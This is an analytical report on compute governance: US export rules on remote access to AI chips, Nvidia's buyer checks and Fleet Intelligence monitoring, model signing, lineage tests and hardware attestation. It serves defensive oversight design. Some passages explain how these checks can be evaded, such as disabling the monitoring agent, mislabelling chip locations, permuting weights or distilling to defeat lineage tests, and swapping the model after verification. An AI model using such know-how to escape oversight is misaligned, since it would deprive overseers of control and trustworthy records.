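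Jones Day explains that a supplier shipping chips without a licence must notify the recipient that anyone who uses or transfers them to give restricted companies more than 12,000,000 TPP must obtain one. The supplier must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's KYC guidance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This notice makes it hard for a neocloud to claim that it didn't know about the rule.

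Data centers that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, and applying by then isn't enough. WilmerHale finds the provision unclear because BIS does not say which existing prohibition the licence would lift. Operators that fail to get a licence risk future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is a serious threat to a business that must keep buying new chips, but less so to one that already has all it needs.

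BIS also announced a new reading of the 2023 rule, which requires a licence for exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another listed country. BIS now says these words have always covered a data center in which such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. The test depends on the company's share, so it can apply to a much smaller site. For example, a Chinese company that rents 120 of a data center's 200 H100s has under 2,000,000 TPP but 60% of the capacity. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. National Law Review objects that this makes the ban retroactive, since chip sellers and data centers had been following what seemed to be the law, at least as BIS enforced it.

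### Five countries and an advantage for American companies

Separately from the threshold, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the chips are for. BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up with prohibited users. Holland & Knight also report a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and the department has said it could take measures such as import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

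In the five countries, the requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US and the supplier reports to BIS every month. The reports list the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American hyperscaler can therefore equip a data center in Jakarta by having its supplier file monthly reports, while an Indonesian neocloud has to wait for a decision from the US government. For enforcing conditions through compute providers, this difference may matter as much as the threshold. It favors the large American companies that the US government can most easily regulate, and makes it harder for a local competitor to serve customers those companies refuse.

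Governments in the region also have reasons to want better records. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

### The January rule for chips sent to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already made customer checks part of an export rule in January 2026, for chips going to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for licences on certain chips with case-by-case review for transactions that meet a list of conditions. One condition is that the recipient has know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to screen out unauthorised remote users. Another limits the total shipped to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships to customers in the US.

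The January and November rules make different companies responsible for screening users. In January, BIS required the buyer in China to screen the people who log in to its machines as a condition of getting a licence. Under the November rule, a data center in Norway or Malaysia checks its customers so that its supplier can show that no licence is needed. The January condition is weaker in one respect, because BIS has to trust the buyer to keep out users it may have strong reasons to serve. The data center in Norway also wants to please its customers, but its supplier has to see the results of its checks and loses the sale if they are missing.

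According to the law firm Pillsbury, the January rule also requires an independent laboratory in the US to test a sample from each batch of chips. The laboratory must have suitable qualifications, meet rules on conflicts of interest and have no controlling owner from China or another listed country. It tests only the chips, not the models that will run on them, but a government could set up the testing of AI models in much the same way.

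### Ownership is easier to check than a model

The exception for recommender systems is the only part of the November rule where a model's purpose matters. No licence is needed if the data center provides restricted companies with computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and social media companies use such systems to rank products or posts. To qualify, the system may only rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and may not generate new content. Someone therefore has to state what the customer's model does, and a provider that rents out bare machines couldn't verify this from its usage meters.

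Everything else the supplier has to find out concerns who the customer is, whom it works for and how much computing power it uses. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS's AI-related reasons for the rule are faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and shifts in the military balance. But BIS uses the customer's nationality as a proxy for those dangers. A Chinese hospital group with a carefully tested diagnostic model could need a licence. A Norwegian company could run a stolen model with its safety training removed on the same servers, and the rule would not require the neocloud to ask about it.

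A government could try to use the same chain of questions for provenance or safety. The November rule gives each company its own reason to question the next one, because it may lose its supply of chips if it has no answer to pass on. Compute providers otherwise lack this incentive. The chain of questions also works without anyone inspecting the machines.

The method suits questions about ownership because most companies can answer them. A company has shareholders, a parent and usually some official registration, so the neocloud can check the answer against records, although a determined owner can still hide behind shell companies. The neocloud has no such records for checking a small deployer's account of its model, and most small deployers have no recognised safety certificate. If the law treated a missing answer as a bad one, as BIS does with data centers, honest firms with nothing to show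 would lose access along with dishonest ones.

### Whether BIS had the power to do this

BIS's authority over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS describes the November rule as a logical extension of existing controls, and much of it uses a familiar kind of restriction, which bars a supplier from shipping a product that it knows someone will use in a prohibited way. But WilmerHale doubts that the law clearly supports every part of the rule. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. Cloud companies have widely relied on that advice, and the rule makes a large exception to it.

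BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips and other technologies through cloud services. Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's powers, which makes it awkward for BIS to claim that it already had the powers in the bill. BIS could reply that it wanted Congress to settle the question, and that supporting a clearer law isn't an admission that the old one is insufficient.

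The doubt seems most serious for chips that are already abroad. BIS's ordinary work is licensing exports, so it can refuse a license when a server maker is about to ship 2,000 H100s. But if a Norwegian company has owned the chips for a year and rents time on them to a new customer, BIS has to argue that a transfer has taken place. If a court rejected that argument, suppliers would still have to ask about customers before each new shipment, but BIS would lose much of its control over the chips after they shipped.

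Agencies may also have disagreed over whether to issue the rule. WilmerHale infers this from BIS's announcement, which credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. The Remote Access Security Act had some bipartisan support but had not become law when the firm wrote on 18 November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

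## Nvidia's conditions for cloud companies that use its chips

Nvidia designs the chips that most neoclouds rent out, and it can turn down customers without needing a statute. During 2026, it tightened its conditions for companies that might smuggle those chips into China or rent them to Chinese customers. Nvidia announced one of these conditions, and press reports citing unnamed people describe the others. They show how far one supplier can dictate terms to many smaller compute providers.

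### Limits on buyers and on their customers

The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Nvidia had more than halved the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips (Nair, *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*). After closer scrutiny of buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of companies that passed tougher checks. Its staff visited data centers, verified contracts and interviewed end users. More than half of its previous customers, particularly neoclouds, failed the first review but could make changes and reapply. The Commerce Department reportedly provided oversight and political backing. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, which relied on three people.

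On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had gone further by setting a condition on the neoclouds' own customers. It had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reports that sales staff and regional teams passed this on, apparently without any official document, and that it applied worldwide but only to new contracts. According to Yeni Safak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when AFP asked.

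It is hard to know what the 51% refers to without a written text. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* describes it as a share of revenue, which may differ from the share of computing power. A neocloud that charged its Chinese customers higher prices could exceed a revenue limit while renting them less than half of its chips.

The instruction also differs from the November export rule, which mainly counts computing power. If a neocloud in Malaysia had 2,000 H100s and rented 49% of them to Chinese companies, it would comply with Nvidia's reported instruction, but those 980 chips would have a combined TPP of about 15.5 million, above the rule's limit of 12 million. A much smaller neocloud could stay far below 12 million and still break Nvidia's condition. A representative of a Singapore-based cloud company said that strict enforcement would "definitely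 hurt business", because it was hard to find enough other customers outside the US.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia next required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in a software-based monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, Bloomberg reported on 6 November. Partners get a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It was unclear whether existing partners would also have to enrol.

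On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence service, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no timetable. Nvidia also had not disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that fail to comply.

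The service depends on an agent, a small program that the operator installs on each machine. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the operator downloads the agent, creates an enrolment token (a code that links the machine to the operator's account) and runs a command to connect the agent to Nvidia's service. The machine appears on the operator's dashboard within about five minutes. The agent then reports the chips' usage, power draw, temperature and faults, along with details of the processor, memory, disks, network and installed drivers. Nvidia says the agent can read this information but cannot change the machine's configuration. The company has published the agent's source code so that operators can check what it collects.

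The dashboard is less reliable as evidence of where a chip is. Operators themselves assign each machine to a "compute zone", such as a data center or country, so a dishonest operator could presumably assign a machine in Shenzhen to a zone called Malaysia. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had also developed a way to estimate location from the delay in messages between a customer's systems and Nvidia's servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Nvidia had at that point demonstrated it only in private and had not formally confirmed that the software could locate a chip. The user guide describes no such test, and Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations for the audits.

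The physics behind the method is simple. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

greatest possible distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose an operator says its chips are in Johor, across the strait from Singapore. If a server in Singapore sends a message and gets the reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. But if the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen or in Johor on a slow connection. The operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so the test is better at confirming true claims than exposing false ones. The test also needs a server near each site and some assurance that the reply comes from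 the chip itself, not another machine in Johor.

Fleet Intelligence has a stronger check on a chip's identity. The chip measures its own firmware, the basic software that controls it, and signs the measurements using a certificate that Nvidia can trace back to itself. Nvidia's verification service compares the measurements with reference values created when Nvidia built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, but works only on Blackwell and newer chips. H100s and H200s can enrol without it, so for those chips Nvidia has to rely on reports from software running on the operator's machine.

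None of these checks identifies the customer, the model or what the model is used for. If the tenancy-law firm rented a server from an enrolled neocloud, the dashboard would show eight healthy chips and how busy they were. It would show much the same if the server were running a stolen model with its safety training removed. A neocloud could also rent every chip to a Chinese AI lab without moving any of them, so the chips' location doesn't show who is using them.

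A customer that rents a bare machine could also remove the agent, so the neocloud would probably have to forbid this in the rental terms.

### How many chips the service covers

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. Solstice, a single computer that Nvidia is building with Oracle and the US Department of Energy, will have 100,000 Blackwell chips. Nvidia's own cloud service already runs hundreds of thousands of chips. OpenAI and Oracle have planned data centers with over two million AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 50% of Nvidia’s data center revenue comes from three customers* (2025).

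Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of the total number of chips. Three unnamed customers paid it $21.9 billion in one quarter of 2025, about 53% of its data-center revenue, so that revenue was about $41 billion. TechRadar gives an international price of about $600,000 for a "rack" of B300 chips, which at that price is probably a server with eight chips. That is $75,000 per chip, so $41 billion would buy about 550,000 chips.

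This estimate is rough, because the revenue includes networking equipment and the server price includes parts that Nvidia doesn't sell. But it suggests that Nvidia sells several times as many chips in three months as it has enrolled in Fleet Intelligence in total. Some of the enrolled chips probably belong to American companies. The new requirement doesn't cover Lambda, an American neocloud that tried the service early.

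### Control over the next shipment

Neoclouds accept these conditions because they need more chips. In late November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with the new export rule. According to CNA's copy of the article, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, the halt led some bankers to stop issuing about $500 million in credit for a plan by Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, to rent computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Nvidia declined to comment, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

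Nvidia has less power over its largest customers. A small neocloud may have to close if Nvidia stops supplying it, but Nvidia would hurt its own business by cutting off one of the three customers that provide half of its data-center revenue. The Fleet Intelligence requirement covers only neoclouds outside the US, so it doesn't affect a deployer that rents from an American hyperscaler.

The threat also means little to a company that plans to buy once, resell the chips and disappear. In March 2026 US prosecutors accused people associated with Supermicro of helping to divert servers to China. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), prosecutors say that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Some press accounts describe that whole amount as smuggled, but Exame reports the narrower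 claim that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. The alleged scheme used unmarked boxes for the real servers and replicas to fool inspectors.

Fleet Intelligence would make the replicas less useful, since an empty case can't produce a signature. But the real servers could still go to China with the agent switched off. Nvidia would see that the machines had stopped reporting, but the operator could say they had broken down or were in storage, and someone would have to check in person. By then the chips might be in use in China, and Nvidia could punish the intermediary only by refusing future orders.

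Smuggling pays well enough that some buyers may accept that penalty. TechRadar reports that B300 equipment priced at about $600,000 elsewhere sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) cites a report from the same month that tied 32 restricted B300 chips to China Telecom, a state-owned company, after someone left a monitoring tool exposed online. As four eight-chip servers, they would have cost about $2.4 million abroad and over $11 million in China. This account is second-hand and doesn't explain how China Telecom would have obtained the chips, but it suggests that Nvidia's controls may have missed some of its newest chips.

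Even a complete count of a cloud company's chips may not resolve concerns about who uses them. C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia says it has counted all its chips there. But Chinese companies also leased access from Megaspeed, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. In late November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to ship it goods covered by US export rules.

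### Whether Nvidia could ask about models

Nvidia could add a clause to its terms requiring a neocloud in Norway, for example, to serve only customers who name the AI model they run and provide a safety test for it. As under the November rule, the neocloud would have good reason to ask for both, since its next shipment of chips would depend on it.

Checking the answers would be much harder. Nvidia's staff can visit a neocloud that spends millions of dollars on chips and interview its main users, but they can't do this for thousands of deployers that each rent a server or two. Fleet Intelligence wouldn't help either. Its identity check works because Nvidia makes the firmware and knows what the measurements should be, but Nvidia has nothing to compare the tenancy firm's fine-tuned weights with. Newer hardware can sign a record of the software it loads, but someone would still have to decide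 which models were acceptable.

Nvidia also opposes any mechanism for switching chips off remotely, arguing that hackers could exploit it. The company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). If a neocloud ignored a condition about models, Nvidia could withhold new chips, but the neocloud could keep running the ones it had.

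Nvidia has strong reasons to impose conditions concerning China. The US government can refuse export licences, and Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement the day before its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress. S&P Global Ratings has warned of a possible downgrade, partly because of stricter export controls and allegations of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Nvidia faces no comparable pressure over the safety of a small company's model, though acting first might earn it some goodwill from governments and perhaps help it avoid a stricter law.

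Nvidia would risk losing sales if it imposed a safety condition. Neoclouds that turned deployers away would have idle chips and order fewer new ones. Other chip makers could offer their products without the condition. Nvidia already worries about this in its dealings with China. In its response to the report about the 51% instruction, it argued that clouds built on foreign chips would lead to foreign models and applications. A safety condition could also push neoclouds toward foreign chips.

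Nvidia publishes its own open-weight models, called Nemotron, so like the cloud companies that sell managed models, it would have a conflict of interest if it decided which models neoclouds could accept. Competition authorities might take an interest. If Nvidia communicated such a condition orally, as it reportedly did with the 51% limit, a deployer that lost its server might never see the rule or learn how to appeal.

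Nvidia could more easily ask about a model's origin than its safety. The tenancy firm can name the release it downloaded without paying for a test, and the neocloud could add that question to its sign-up form. But the answer proves little unless the neocloud can compare the firm's files with the original release.

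## Checking where a model came from with signatures and lineage tests

A provider can check a deployer's claim about where its model came from by comparing the deployer's files with a signed record of the original release, or by testing statistically whether the model descends from the one the deployer named. Comparing files will almost certainly identify an exact copy, but it stops working once anyone changes the model, as the tenancy firm did when it fine-tuned its download. A statistical test can identify a changed model, but it is sometimes wrong.

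### How a developer signs a model

Software companies have long signed their programs so that users can tell whether someone has tampered with them. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for signing AI models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the format works.

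Suppose a developer is releasing a model with seven billion parameters, stored in four large files of weights and a few small settings files. A signing program computes a hash of each file, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The program lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with the developer's private key. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the weight files don't change.

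To check a copy, the provider uses the matching public key to verify the signature on the manifest. It then hashes its files and compares the results with the hashes listed in the manifest. The copy passes only if every file matches.

If a developer keeps one private key for years, a thief could steal it and sign altered models in the developer's name. Many developers therefore use Sigstore, a free signing service that needs no permanent key. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the signature to that account. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log where entries can be added but not changed. According to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, users can check that a signature appears in the log, and developers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

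The provider also has to decide whose signature it will accept. Otherwise someone could alter a model, sign it under their own name and pass the check. IBM's *Signature verification* therefore tells users of its Granite models which IBM email address to expect. The OpenSSF format also allows bare keys and self-signed certificates, which don't identify the signer unless the provider already knows the key.

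### Who signs, and who checks

Several large companies now sign their models. Nvidia signs everything it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, signs all the Command models it hosts on Hugging Face, according to its *Securing AI supply chains* (2025). Google has tried signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which a developer uploads a model as usual and Kaggle signs it automatically under the developer's account, so signing would add almost no work for a small firm. But OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) lists integration with more model-hosting sites as future work.

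Signing a model affects a deployer only if someone checks the signature and acts on the result. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes the project's tool for doing this in Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. When someone starts a program that carries a particular label, the tool first runs a small program that looks up the expected signer and verifies the model's files. If the check fails, the main program doesn't start. The developers called the tool an early proof of concept, but Red Hat now distributes a version in its software catalogue.

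A cloud company could use the same method to refuse unknown models, but not on a machine the customer controls. The tool checks only programs that carry the label, so a customer who runs the cluster can leave the label off. The customer could also start a program with a properly signed model and then have it download another. To prevent both, the provider would have to run the cluster itself, apply the check to every program and block other ways of loading weights. Renting infrastructure would then be much more like buying a managed service.

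The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, suggests in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that model-hosting sites check signatures after upload and reject models whose signatures are invalid or incomplete. It also recommends that users check again just before loading a model, because someone could have altered the files after the first check.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that whoever controlled an account or key signed these exact files. It doesn't show how the developer trained the model or whether the model is safe. A thief can sign a stolen model under his own name, and the signature will be valid. OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) adds that nobody can find malware just by looking at a model's weights, because malicious code becomes apparent only when it runs. If a developer signs an infected model, every copy of it will pass the signature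 check.

Along with the hashes, developers can sign other statements about a model. CoSAI describes statements about the process and inputs that produced the model, and about properties such as its score on a given test. But the signature shows only who made the statement. If a statement is false, CoSAI's remedy is for users to stop trusting whoever signed it. Losing that trust should worry Nvidia or IBM, which have reputations to lose, much more than a five-person firm that can quickly open a new account.

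### Testing descent from a model's answers

If the tenancy firm doesn't disclose its model's origin, or lies about it, a provider can look for traces of the original in the model's behavior. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that requires only sending prompts to the model. Outsiders could in principle use it on a product like Cursor's Composer 2, whose weights they can't download.

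The tester sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect model and to its possible parent, and records the first token each one produces. It avoids prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because unrelated models would agree on those too. The similarity of the two models is the share of prompts on which they agree:

similarity = matching first tokens ÷ number of prompts

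This number means little by itself because unrelated models also agree fairly often. The tester therefore measures how often the suspect agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. The tester concludes that the suspect derives from the possible parent only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspect agrees with any control.

Suppose the tenancy firm's model agrees with its suspected parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts, and with the closest of ten controls on 1,200. The similarities are 50% and 40%, and the usual test for comparing two proportions gives

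z = (0.50 − 0.40) ÷ √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 7.8

With ten controls, the strictest comparison requires a z of only about 2.6, so chance can hardly explain the difference. If the parent had scored 41%, z would have been about 0.8 and the test would have been inconclusive.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on over 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents the test identified were correct (precision), and it found 80–90% of the true derivatives (recall). They got similar results with only 500 prompts by choosing ones on which models tend to disagree. On the larger benchmark, going from 1,000 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 68% to 77% but lowered precision from 94% to 92%.

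Precision on the larger benchmark fell below 10% with only four randomly chosen controls, because a specialised model can look closely related to another in the same field when all the controls are general-purpose. To test the tenancy firm's model fairly, a provider should probably include other legal models as controls.

When the suspected parent was known in advance, precision was close to 100%, but recall hardly changed. A provider that asks customers to name their base model and then checks the answer would therefore rarely confirm a false claim, but it would fail to confirm 10–20% of true ones. If it treated every unconfirmed claim as false, it would turn away many honest firms.

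### Testing descent from the weights

A provider that can read the weights has more direct evidence. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that compares a sample of a model's weights with samples from 37 well-known base models. The tool picks sample positions by a fixed rule, so it compares the same positions in every model of the same shape. For a seven-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes on an ordinary connection.

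The tool combines four measures, including how closely the sampled weights line up and how their spread changes from layer to layer. It reports a match only when the estimated probability of descent is at least 90%, and labels anything between 50% and 90% suggestive but unresolved. Bin Adil and Aamir chose this design because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed derivative.

In a trial on models whose makers had documented the parent, the test identified the right parent for all 13 models scored and made no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. These results are good, but the trial was small. With no errors in 107 comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%. Even a 1% rate would be a problem for a large provider. If 10 of its 1,000 customers secretly ran a forbidden model, a test that caught all 10 would also wrongly flag about 10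 of the other 990.

A provider that refuses service on such evidence should expect disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. On one measure of the weights, the two models had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied the claim, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the figures for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. A small firm that loses service over a similar score would need the comparison figures and a way to have the test repeated.

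### One model through three changes

Suppose the tenancy firm downloads the seven-billion-parameter model and fine-tunes it on its housing questions. It then compresses the result by storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, so that it fits on a cheaper chip. Later it merges the uncompressed fine-tuned model with a letter-writing model that someone else fine-tuned from the same base. Merging means averaging the two sets of weights, with no further training.

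| What the firm does | Hash check against the original release | Signed chain of versions | Lineage test on the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downloads the model | Match | Original developer's signature | Exact copy |
| Fine-tunes it | No match | Complete if the firm signs the new version and names the parent | Usually the right parent |
| Compresses it | No match | Complete if the firm signs again | Usually the right parent, but sometimes the wrong kind of change, or no verdict |
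| Merges it with another model | No match | Complete if the firm names both parents | Right family; the mixture only if the tester knows which parents to try |

After the download, the hash check can't distinguish a harmless change to the model from a dangerous one. Light fine-tuning may barely change the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a similarity of 0.9998 between Llama 2 and one fine-tuned version, where 1 means the weights point in exactly the same direction. The two models would still have completely different hashes.

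Some lineage tests become less reliable after heavier training. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that similarity scores from two weight-based methods dropped clearly on extensively fine-tuned models, while scores from the paper's own method stayed close to 1 on all its fine-tuned models. One of the two weight-based methods is among the four measures that Bin Adil and Aamir combine.

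The tool may label a compressed copy of a model as a fine-tuned one, because rounding the weights to 4 bits shifts them about as much as light fine-tuning does. The copy's descent can still be obvious. A 4-bit copy of the model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool can't read some compressed formats at all. In one such case it gave no verdict, though it still ranked the true parent first.

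A merge is easier to analyse than it might seem, because averaging leaves a simple arithmetic trace. Suppose that at one position the base model's weight is 0.500, the tenancy model's is 0.510 and the letter-writing model's is 0.496. If the firm merges them in a ratio of 60 to 40, the new weight is 0.6 × 0.510 + 0.4 × 0.496 = 0.5044. Measured as differences from the base,

0.0044 = 0.6 × 0.010 + 0.4 × (−0.004)

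Many other mixtures would fit this single position, but only one fits hundreds of thousands of positions well. Bin Adil and Aamir used this fact to estimate the share of each model in Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, and each estimate was within about 0.011 of the published share. Their tool still did not certify Monarch-7B as a merge, because two of the three models were very similar and the merging method had added noise.

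The tester also has to include the right parents among the candidates. If the tester overlooks the letter-writing model because it is obscure, the calculation will assign its share to another relative. Newer methods try to find several parents at once. *FNF* (2026) reports identifying the origin of a model that combined three others, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that aims to find every parent with a chosen level of confidence.

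### What the host has to let the provider see

These checks need different kinds of access, and a provider that rents out infrastructure has almost none of it. Checking hashes requires reading every file in full, and checking a signed chain also requires the signature of each earlier version. The weight test needs only a sample of the files, but the provider would still have to read the customer's disk, which companies like AWS have designed their systems to prevent. The customer could grant access or upload the model to a checking service, but a dishonest customer would upload something else.

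The output test needs no access to the disk, but it compares the first tokens that models produce after random scraps of text. A housing-law assistant probably adds its own instructions to each prompt and refuses to discuss other subjects, so the provider would need a direct connection to the model. Even then, the firm could connect the provider to a different model, because proving which model is running at a given moment requires special hardware.

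Lineage tests may also fail when a developer tries hard to defeat them, and Nikolić and colleagues exclude deliberate evasion from their study. A developer can rearrange a network's units and the weights that connect them, which moves most of the weights but leaves the model's answers exactly the same. This defeats three of the four measures in Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, although the fourth should still work and tests of the model's outputs should be unaffected. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have beaten fingerprints that researchers had thought robust.

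A developer can also copy a model's behaviour by training a new model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. The new model inherits no weights, so comparing the two models' weights cannot reveal the connection.

Developers can help identify stolen copies of a model by planting a hidden fingerprint before release, such as a secret response to a secret prompt. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), such fingerprints survived compression, and most survived fine-tuning on two public datasets. A provider could recognise a stolen model this way only if the owner had planted a fingerprint and was willing to share the test. For an ordinary weight test, the owner of a secret model could perhaps give the provider its sampled fingerprint, about 1.5 megabytes in Bin Adil and Aamir's format, instead of the whole model.

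### A record that links the versions

A hash identifies one version of a model, but a provider also needs to know how the versions are connected. A bill of materials for AI (AI-BOM) lists what went into a model, such as its parent models, training data and software. Companies already use such lists for ordinary software so they can look up which products contain a component when someone finds a flaw in it.

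For the tenancy firm's merged model, the list would give the hashes of both parents, the 60-to-40 ratio and the person who merged them. The entry for the fine-tuned parent would name the original release and the 3,000 housing questions. If researchers later found a hidden fault in the original model, a provider could use the entries to find every version that inherited it. In a conference talk, Maruseac (2025) similarly described a company combining AI-BOMs with signatures and other records to find every model trained on a poisoned dataset.

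According to Sharif, two general formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can already record a model's lineage. Sharif's draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, would add signed statements at each stage, from the training data through compression to deployment. Without a signature, anyone who handles the record could change it.

The tools for a complete signed chain are unfinished. CoSAI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* describes three levels of adoption: signing the files, linking each version to its predecessors, and attaching detailed statements that software can check against a company's rules. Nvidia, IBM and Cohere have adopted file signing. In early 2026, OpenSSF's working group was still discussing how to represent lineage and had only recently set up a team for provenance from training to release.

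Even a complete chain depends on the firm telling the truth. A firm that started from a stolen model could name a respectable parent, give that parent's correct hash and sign the record. The two methods are most useful together here, because the signed record gives the provider a specific claim that a lineage test can check without searching through every known model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool raises a warning when the weights clearly contradict a stated parent, but treats a missing statement as simply missing.

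### Models that nobody documented

Many people who publish models couldn't produce such a record. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier study that found over 60% of its models named no parent. Some are merges of merges whose makers kept no notes or are no longer involved. If providers suddenly demanded a complete lineage, hobbyists and small firms would lose access because of gaps they didn't create and can't fill.

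A provider could avoid most of this by applying the duty only from the next release. CoSAI's account of signing fits this approach, since whoever modifies a model can attach a new signature that extends its lineage. The tenancy firm would sign its current files and name the parent model, or write "unknown" if it doesn't know it. From then on, it would record each change when making it. This is little work for a small firm, because it knows what changes it is making now, even if it can't reconstruct what someone else did three years ago. The signing software is free and runs with a single command.

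If existing models needed less documentation than new releases, firms would have a reason to pass off new models as old ones. The provider could set a deadline for registering existing models in a public log like Sigstore's, where nobody can backdate an entry. A firm that missed the deadline would have to document its model as a new release. If the parent model was unknown, the provider could run a lineage test and record the result as an estimate.

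The exemption would leave a gap for as long as people kept using old models. A firm could run an undocumented model from 2025 unchanged for years without ever having to explain it to the provider. Most firms will probably want something newer soon, but someone who chose an old model because its safety training had been removed would have no reason to update it.

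## Proving with hardware that a model passed a safety test

A deployer can show its cloud company a signed model and then run a different one. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a record of the software it has loaded, could prevent this. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already checks the firmware of newer chips this way. Researchers have since extended the method to AI models, so the signed record can include the result of a safety test.

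### How remote attestation works

The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts this area's memory, so the machine's operating system and the cloud company's staff should not be able to read or change it. The protocol has five steps.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into the hardware, where software can't extract it, and publishes a certificate that anyone can use to check the signatures.
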